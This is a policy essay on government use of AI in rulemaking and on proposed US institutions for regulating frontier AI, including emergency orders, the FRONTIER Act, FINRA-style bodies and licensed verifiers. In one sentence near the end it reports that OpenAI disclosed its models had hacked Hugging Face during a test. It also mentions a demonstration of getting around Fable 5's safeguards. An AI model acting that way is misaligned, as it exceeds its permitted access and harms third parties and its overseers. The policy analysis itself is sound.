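The US Department of Transportation also plans to use AI to write new rules. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 employees how a version of Google's Gemini could draft them, according to ProPublica. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

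GAO's averages give a rough idea of how much time this could save. The Transportation rules in its sample took 3.3 years on average, 1.5 of them before the proposal. If the department met Zerzan's 30 days and the White House then took its full 90 days, the proposal would appear after about four months. The total would fall to about 2.1 years, a saving of more than a third. This estimate assumes that officials spend most of the time before the proposal writing, but much of that time probably goes on gathering evidence and deciding what the rule should require. One employee recalled that the document Gemini produced in the demonstration looked like a proposal but seemed to lack the text of the regulation.

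Drafting with AI saves time only if checking and repairing the draft takes less work than writing it. The lawyers who draft bills for the House of Representatives are receiving more and more AI-written proposals from members' offices, and sometimes spend longer fixing them than they would have spent starting from scratch, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, which relays reporting by Politico. Some drafts cite earlier laws incorrectly, and others define "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude Washington, D.C. and tribal nations from a programme. Staff who let AI write the bill also learn less about its subject. These offices were using general chatbots, so a tool built for the job could do better.

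In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, compares a language model to a capable junior employee whose work a manager must review. Ascher thinks agencies should generate no more text than their staff can properly check, and should avoid AI where checking takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can easily confirm that a model has read one court decision correctly, but it is much harder to confirm that a rule fits every relevant decision. On this view, the number of experts available to check drafts limits how fast agencies can work, and the Transportation Department has lost more than 100 lawyers since January 2025.

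Public comments are a difficult case because an agency that misses an important objection can lose the whole rule in court. Contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand, as Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now use AI to label each comment as for, against or neutral, and the Transportation Department uses it to sort them, according to Lee's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Ascher suggests running the software on comments from past rules and comparing the results with what staff found at the time. That would measure how often the software misses something without anyone rereading the new comments.

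### Whether courts will accept machine-written reasons

American courts expect an agency to connect the evidence to its decision. A ruling in May 2026 gives the first indication of how they might treat reasons that came from a chatbot. In 2025, two DOGE employees pasted descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities into ChatGPT and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants based on the answers, including one for a whaling museum that had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience.

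The government argued that ChatGPT had only provided context. The court held that the chatbot's classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes", because officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers (Ascher 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*). It found the grant cancellations unconstitutional. The case does not settle how a court would treat a regulation, but an agency that adopts a model's reasoning should expect to be held responsible for it.

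The court could rule on the use of ChatGPT only because the lawsuit had revealed the exchange. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out that agencies do not disclose which rules they drafted with AI, so opponents cannot know which ones to challenge on that ground. Courts also normally presume that officials have done their work properly. Dooling thinks that presumption was easier to accept when people could assume that agencies wrote their own rules, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Agencies could solve much of this problem by publishing the prompts and the model's output with each proposal. This would also be a new procedural requirement, but it would add little work because the software can keep the record automatically.

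According to Skerry (2026), Public Citizen, the advocacy group that measured how long rules take, thinks the federal government should not use AI in rulemaking at all. In *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which is on the opposite political side, welcomes AI for finding rules that duplicate each other or depart from the statute. But it warns that an agency usually has to defend the reasoning it published with a final rule, so even a small error could lead a court to strike the rule down. This distinction between using AI to search rules and using it to write them fits the evidence from San Francisco and Congress.

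### More paperwork than officials can read

AI also makes it easier for the public to write to the government. Schneider told ChinaTalk listeners that he had filed one federal records request in seven years and then five in two weeks. His guest Luukas Ilves, formerly Estonia's chief information officer and later an adviser to the Ukrainian government, said that records requests and grant applications were arriving in unprecedented numbers, a problem known as agentic flooding.

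AI could make rulemaking better or worse. Bagley blames industry's advantage on the cost of technical submissions. That cost is falling, and a small charity can now produce a submission in an afternoon. But firms can also send far more of them, and agencies would have to deal with them all. If agencies rely on AI summaries to do this, each side may end up not reading what the other has written.

Ilves fears that governments will try to limit AI-assisted applications by requiring visits in person or declarations that applicants didn't use AI, which would make services worse for people who have good reasons to apply. He wants governments to redesign the services instead. This is part of a broader proposal in *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), under which AI agents would handle much of the routine work of government. EDRM's *The Agentic State* (2025) reports that a later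 version, launched at a summit in Tallinn, covers twelve layers of government, from services and procurement to policymaking. Ilves thinks that within five years the best governments could complete almost any service, even a building permit, in about a minute.

The evidence for that is still thin. The examples in the interview are Ukraine's chatbot for public services, Singaporean civil servants who build their own software with AI, and Estonia's AI tools for procurement. These uses are promising, but without before-and-after figures for time or errors, they do not show how much faster government became. None of them involves repealing or rewriting a rule. Ilves says Estonia and Singapore have automated services that follow fixed rules, but even Estonia would not yet automate a permit for a pavement café, because someone has to judge photographs and risks.

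### Should agencies change first?

Ann Lewis's *AI in government* (2026), a commentary for the Niskanen Center, warns of "faster inefficiency". Her example is the paper retirement files that OPM keeps underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. Software could extract the data from a scanned file in seconds, but a person would still have to fetch the paper. Lewis wants agencies to define the problem, reduce the number of offices that must approve each decision, and try AI on low-risk work first. She thinks the agentic state is a worthwhile long-term aim, but notes that an AI agent can do only what its permissions allow. In the federal government, those permissions come from the same security law that Pahlka uses to illustrate the cascade of rigidity.

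Pahlka agrees that politics is the main obstacle, but thinks cheap analysis can change the politics. Nobody has tested whether New Jersey's legislators would accept a much shorter set of rules, because nobody has shown them one. San Francisco's experience supports her view. Chiu said that, given the length of the code, his office would probably never have attempted the project without STARA. The city did not have to reorganise itself first, but it did have lawyers to check the results and departments that knew which reports they used. An agency that has lost those people would get the same list but find it much harder to judge.

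A shorter draft could also reopen old disputes. Pahlka says legislators often write detailed rules because they can agree on the steps but not on the purpose. Some want unemployment insurance to get people back to work quickly, for instance, while others mainly want to stop improper payments. Before a law passes, AI could help by showing legislators how each version would affect claimants. They would still have to choose between the versions, and some of New Jersey's 7,119 pages probably exist because an earlier legislature did not want to make that kind of choice.

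## Proposals for institutions that could act quickly on AI

Officials need legal authority to make a rule, even if software helps them draft it. When the Commerce Department wanted Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it had to look for that authority in an export law. Company executives, scholars and members of Congress have proposed six main ways to give governments better authority. The most detailed federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines several of them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July.

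| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | For how long | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency orders with a written finding | Commerce, after a finding by CAISSI | Broad, ongoing harm | The same day, if the finding is ready | 30 days, then only with new evidence | Courts, or Congress by passing a law |
| Specialised regulator | A new federal agency | Tests and company records | Months or years for a rule, at once for an order | Until the agency changes it | Courts and Congress |
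| Industry body like FINRA | A body that AI companies fund | Its own tests of each new model | Up to 30 days before release | Tests change about every three months | A federal agency |
| Licensed private regulators | Firms with a government licence | Their own audits against a public standard | Depends on the firm | As long as the firm keeps its licence | The licensing agency |
| Preparation before rules | Congress, later | What companies disclose and officials learn | Slow now, faster in a crisis | Until Congress chooses rules | Congress |
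| Resilience first | Whoever runs the systems at risk | Known weaknesses | Gradually | As long as somebody maintains the defences | Nobody, since it restricts no model |

### Emergency orders with a written finding

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposes that the government keep its power to act within hours but have to give reasons. Before ordering a company to suspend a widely used model, officials would have to write a finding of broad, ongoing harm. They would send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. CAISSI would judge whether a model was safe, and BIS, the export-control bureau, could restrict a model only after CAISSI issued a written finding. Commerce would also publish its criteria in advance, including how it would distinguish a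 bug that a company can patch from a national emergency.

Under these conditions, the committees would have had the finding behind the Fable 5 order by 5:21 p.m. on Sunday 14 June, 48 hours after the letter reached Anthropic. In fact, the head of BIS was still explaining the decision to a House committee in July. The order would have lapsed on 12 July, but Lutnick withdrew it on 30 June, so the expiry date would not have mattered.

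Officials would have needed the written finding before they sent the letter. They reportedly had a demonstration that people could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards, which is evidence of a weakness, but no public evidence shows that anyone was using it to do harm. The finding would also have had to come from the Commerce unit that tests models, whose researchers, by Anthropic's account, thought the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Unless the government had evidence it has never published, it probably could not have issued the order that day and would have had to keep negotiating over a fix while the model stayed online.

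Whether that is a good result depends on the danger. A government that must show ongoing harm cannot act before the first attack, and if a model could help somebody make a pathogen, the first attack might be catastrophic. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this problem by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which can be present or impending. Its thresholds for a catastrophe are the same as in the state laws.

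The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. A final order would need a full written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. The table applies both sets of rules to Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic had used every right of appeal on 13 June.

| Step | What happened | Atlantic Council's rules | FRONTIER Act's provisional order |
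|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Nothing published | Written finding before the order | Preliminary reasons in the order |
| Notice to Congress | None required | By 14 June | By 15 June |
| Reply to a request to lift the order | No deadline | No deadline proposed | By 27 June |
| Ruling after a hearing | No hearing | Left to the published criteria | By 13 July |
| Latest end without renewal | No end date; withdrawn on 30 June | 12 July | 20 July |

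The bill would have given Anthropic several protections it lacked in June. Commerce would have had to describe the danger in its order, set conditions for lifting the order and name any fix that would be enough. It would also have had to give Anthropic a chance to make that fix first, or explain in writing why the danger was too urgent. At the hearing, the department would have had to show its evidence and prove its case.

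The bill's weak point is its limit on the courts. A judge could suspend a provisional order only on a claim that the power itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. Read literally, that would prevent a company from getting a suspension if it accepted the power but said that officials were using it as punishment. Anthropic won its California case against the Pentagon on that kind of claim, and the judge had suspended the Pentagon's measure within 17 days. Under the bill, such a company would first have to put its case to a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary who issued the order.

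The bill also leaves in doubt Anthropic's main defence, that GPT-5.5 could do the same things. It covers help with a cyberweapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which suggests that a model adding nothing new would not be covered. But it exempts information only when people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose model), and GPT-5.5 is a foundation model.

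No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. But an official who cited a smaller danger, such as foreign access to a useful hacking tool, might still send an is-informed letter. Expiry dates can also become ineffective when renewal is easy. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Requiring new evidence or a fresh finding is meant to prevent that, and under the FRONTIER Act a court could review each renewal.

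### A specialised regulator

Emergency orders respond to a model that is already causing alarm, but Fukuyama wants an institution that also regulates AI in ordinary times. Writing in Persuasion shortly after the Fable order, he recalls that Congress once gave the regulation of lorries to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which it had designed for railways. He calls this a mistake because the economics of the two industries were very different. Aviation got its own agencies, and Fukuyama suspects that AI needs one too. He also thinks technical change would almost immediately make any detailed rules in a statute outdated. This suggests a regulator with wide discretion, though he doesn't say how wide.

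Ramzanali and Lenhart also propose a new agency, but for a different reason. They argue that the United States has built up "regulatory debt" by governing new technologies with narrow or borrowed laws, much as programmers build up "technical debt" when they take shortcuts to meet a deadline and make later changes harder. In 1988, for example, Congress protected the privacy of video rentals after a reporter obtained the rental history of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, but it never passed a comprehensive privacy law. Their agency would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection, so that Congress would not have to start again with each new technology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a narrower but stronger agency, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). It would be a federal agency like the one for aviation, with the power from its first day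 to block a model's release.

The best argument against this design comes from Fukuyama's own theory. He argues that an agency with little capacity should have little freedom, and he calls the government's capacity in this field "woefully deficient". A new regulator would get its widest powers when it had the fewest people able to use them. He acknowledges that borrowing expertise from the companies would risk regulatory capture.

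Supporters can reply that capacity can grow quickly when a government pays for it, as it did at Britain's AISI. Congress could also expand an agency's powers as its staff grows. But AISI had no power over companies, so nobody had much reason to fight it. An American agency that could block a release would face lawsuits and lobbying from the start and perhaps, like CAISI, a hostile White House.

The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department and give that official 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering companies' safety frameworks, the licensing of private verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework count as major. All three would go through notice and comment. Even the SEC's quick rules in GAO's sample took longer than 180 days on average, and the EPA has missed most of its deadlines under the Clean Air Act.

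The bill also oddly restricts the under secretary, who, unlike the European Commission, could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If more efficient training let dangerous models fall below the threshold, only Congress could bring them back under the law.

### An industry body on the model of FINRA

If the government cannot attract enough experts, the industry could pay for them, as stockbrokers already do. Brokers fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by the SEC that writes rules for them, inspects them and can expel them. Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed a version for AI in April 2026 and that Google adopted the structure in June.

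The best-known proposal is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It proposes a standards body with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Companies would at first share their most capable models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body would choose which models to cover based on their test results instead of their computing power. It would replace outdated tests perhaps every three months, much faster than an agency can usually change a rule. If the situation became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies.

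Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. On 2 December Ramzanali and Lenhart still described it as one of several ideas people had floated.

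They criticize supporters for copying only part of the FINRA model. FINRA enforces federal securities laws that Congress has been writing since the 1930s, and the SEC, a public agency, approves its work. An AI body would begin with no equivalent law to enforce. They also cite Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who thinks self-regulation can be only a small part of a broader system, and Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even though the SEC oversees it.

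A commentary from the Cato Institute argues that adding the public agency would bring back the delays the design is meant to avoid. In 1934, Congress gave stock exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and punishments. The Constitution also bars Congress from giving private bodies power over unwilling companies unless public officials keep the final say. In a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A body that could keep Claude or Gemini off the market would need at least as much supervision.

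Defenders answer that review and speed can coexist. FINRA changed its rules after that decision, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, which would also give any compulsory scheme only five years to prove itself. Cato suggests matching the procedure to the decision. Private experts could update tests continuously and audit companies under set protocols, but only a public agency could block a release, and it would have to decide by a fixed deadline. Cato would also split the work among several small bodies. One for hacking risks might answer to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the health department. Companies might then look for the most lenient body, so CAISSI would set a minimum standard for all the bodies.

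This answer works best for reviews before release, because a delay then costs the company money. Once a model is on sale, a delay leaves the public exposed. A bill can also make delays in pre-release review a risk to the public, as the American AI Security Act would by letting a company go ahead if the NSA missed its deadline. According to MeriTalk, the NSA could extend its review by another 30 days, and companies would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

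Industry money causes a separate problem. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare it to the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the issuers whose securities they rated, before the agencies lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi advised NIST on AI. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but use only neutral money to decide what counts as safe. They would also tie each company's funding to guaranteed access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw its money or its access. Their hardest question is how to handle secrecy, because a body that held unreleased models from every leading company would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish.

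### Licensed private regulators

FINRA has no competitors, but Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed a market of private regulators. The government would set a required result, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private firms to achieve it by their own methods. AI companies would have to hire one of these firms. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking models, and the government would oversee a handful of regulators instead of writing technical rules itself.

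California has begun a voluntary version with its state-designated verifiers, and the FRONTIER Act would create a compulsory one for the largest developers, defined as companies that over three years took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion developing AI. Each would have to retain a licensed verifier that could see its unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order. This could give the government the evidence it lacked in June, from people who already knew the model.

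One objection is that verifiers would depend on fees from the companies they judge. Few companies would be large enough to need a verifier, so losing a single client could ruin one, and strict verifiers would find it harder to win clients. Hadfield's answer is that verifiers would need a licence, which they could lose. Under the bill, the under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be too risky, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it. Verifiers would also lose their licences if their methods became obsolete. GAO would report every year on whether the market was working and how independent the verifiers were.

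Revocation is a weaker threat than it sounds, because catastrophes are rare. A lax verifier and a careful one could both go for years without a disaster, and the government would struggle to tell them apart. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so keeping their licence would be their main incentive to do the job properly. Their standard is vague too, since they would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. As Martin Shapiro argued about agencies, no expert can settle how much risk to human life a useful product is worth. Under Hadfield's scheme, the government would have to answer that question before handing the rest of the work to verifiers.

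### Preparing before choosing rules

Each of these designs assumes that somebody knows what to regulate. The Institute for Law & AI uses the name "Radical Optionality" for the view that governments should first build up the information, staff and legal options they would need, and choose the rules later. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, takes a similar approach to automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set five conditions for acting now. A measure should:

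1. target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never arrives;
4. avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

Their recommendations cover seven areas, including government capacity, defences against disruption and technology for checking that rivals keep an agreement. They want companies to voluntarily share more about how they make progress, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it described how it had trained GPT-3. They think Congress should require disclosure only about risk, such as how a company manages automated research, what has gone wrong and what values it trains its models to follow. If automated research crossed a danger threshold that the government had set beforehand,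 officials would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work into safety or into spreading existing AI.

A critic could say that this amounts to doing nothing, because information and staff do not stop a dangerous model, and that if one appears before Congress has chosen its rules, officials will again stretch an old statute to cover it. The reply is that governments act well in emergencies when they have prepared, as American officials partly had before the financial rescue of 2008 and the vaccine contracts of 2020.

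Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI companies to slow down, thinks lawmakers should draft legislation now for the next frightening incident. He expects that an angry public will then want to punish the companies, and that most of the legislators involved will know little about AI. A careful text written beforehand would have a better chance than one written that week. But preparing in advance also carries a risk, since the Fable letter relied on a power that Congress had created years earlier for other purposes. The fifth condition therefore matters as much as the others. A power created in advance needs its limits written in from the start, because nobody will have time to add them when officials first use it.

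### Resilience first

The purpose of preparation is still to let the government restrict somebody later. In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the most neglected defence is society's ability to withstand harm. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change, which will be more slowly than the technology. They also want governments to reform their institutions.

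Resilience work includes repairing insecure software, helping hospitals and water companies recover from attacks, and finding out why past attacks succeeded. It does not require anyone to decide whether a model is safe, so there is no order to abuse or challenge in court. It also protects against models that no government can recall, such as Kimi K3, and against foreign developers who ignore American law.

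Some harms are too large for this approach to absorb. A hospital can restore its computers from a backup, but nobody can undo the deaths from an engineered pandemic. Defences also take years to build, while a new model can give attackers new abilities on the day of its release. Kapoor and his co-authors take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which would give slow organisations less time to adapt than their argument suggests. Resilience also requires skilled officials, who are in short supply. CISA would lead much of the work, and members of Congress are already asking whether it has enough people.

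Resilience belongs alongside the other designs and is the easiest to agree on. In November House Republicans introduced bills to create a board at CISA that would investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI, and to bring in specialists from universities and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. A Democrat is co-sponsoring the first bill. The board would have no power to regulate, and nobody would face liability because of its findings.

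### Federal bills after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act was waiting in two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Like the bill to put CAISSI into law, it must be reintroduced if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will control that Congress, having won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues.

The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about overriding state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors had the laws of California, New York and Illinois in mind. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called an earlier draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make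 it do more harm than good. After the sponsors narrowed the override for the July version, he called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced. The bill is stricter than the state laws in one respect, since developers would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a new version of the bill that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. Doing so would lose the bill its Republican co-author, but it would suit Democrats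 who refuse to accept weaker rules than their own states have.

One of those Democrats, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before January. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, and the Homeland Security Department could order them to do so after a serious incident. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The hack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could reach such a model, because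 they cover development and internal use, but only if the danger was catastrophic.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill that would go much further. Proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, it would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress set up a federal safety agency. This reverses the usual order, in which companies keep developing AI while the government hires staff. It would also give developers a strong reason to want the agency to open quickly.

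Passing any of these bills over the president's objection would take more votes than Democrats have. Getting past a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, so they would need four Republicans even if every Democrat agreed. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks this is out of reach at today's level of concern, unless sponsors weaken a bill until it does little. He sees better prospects for adding money for CAISI to a spending or defence bill that the president cannot easily refuse.

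Democrats also disagree about which committees should write the laws. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, did not rule out a special House panel on AI when asked in October. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their committees' control of the subject.
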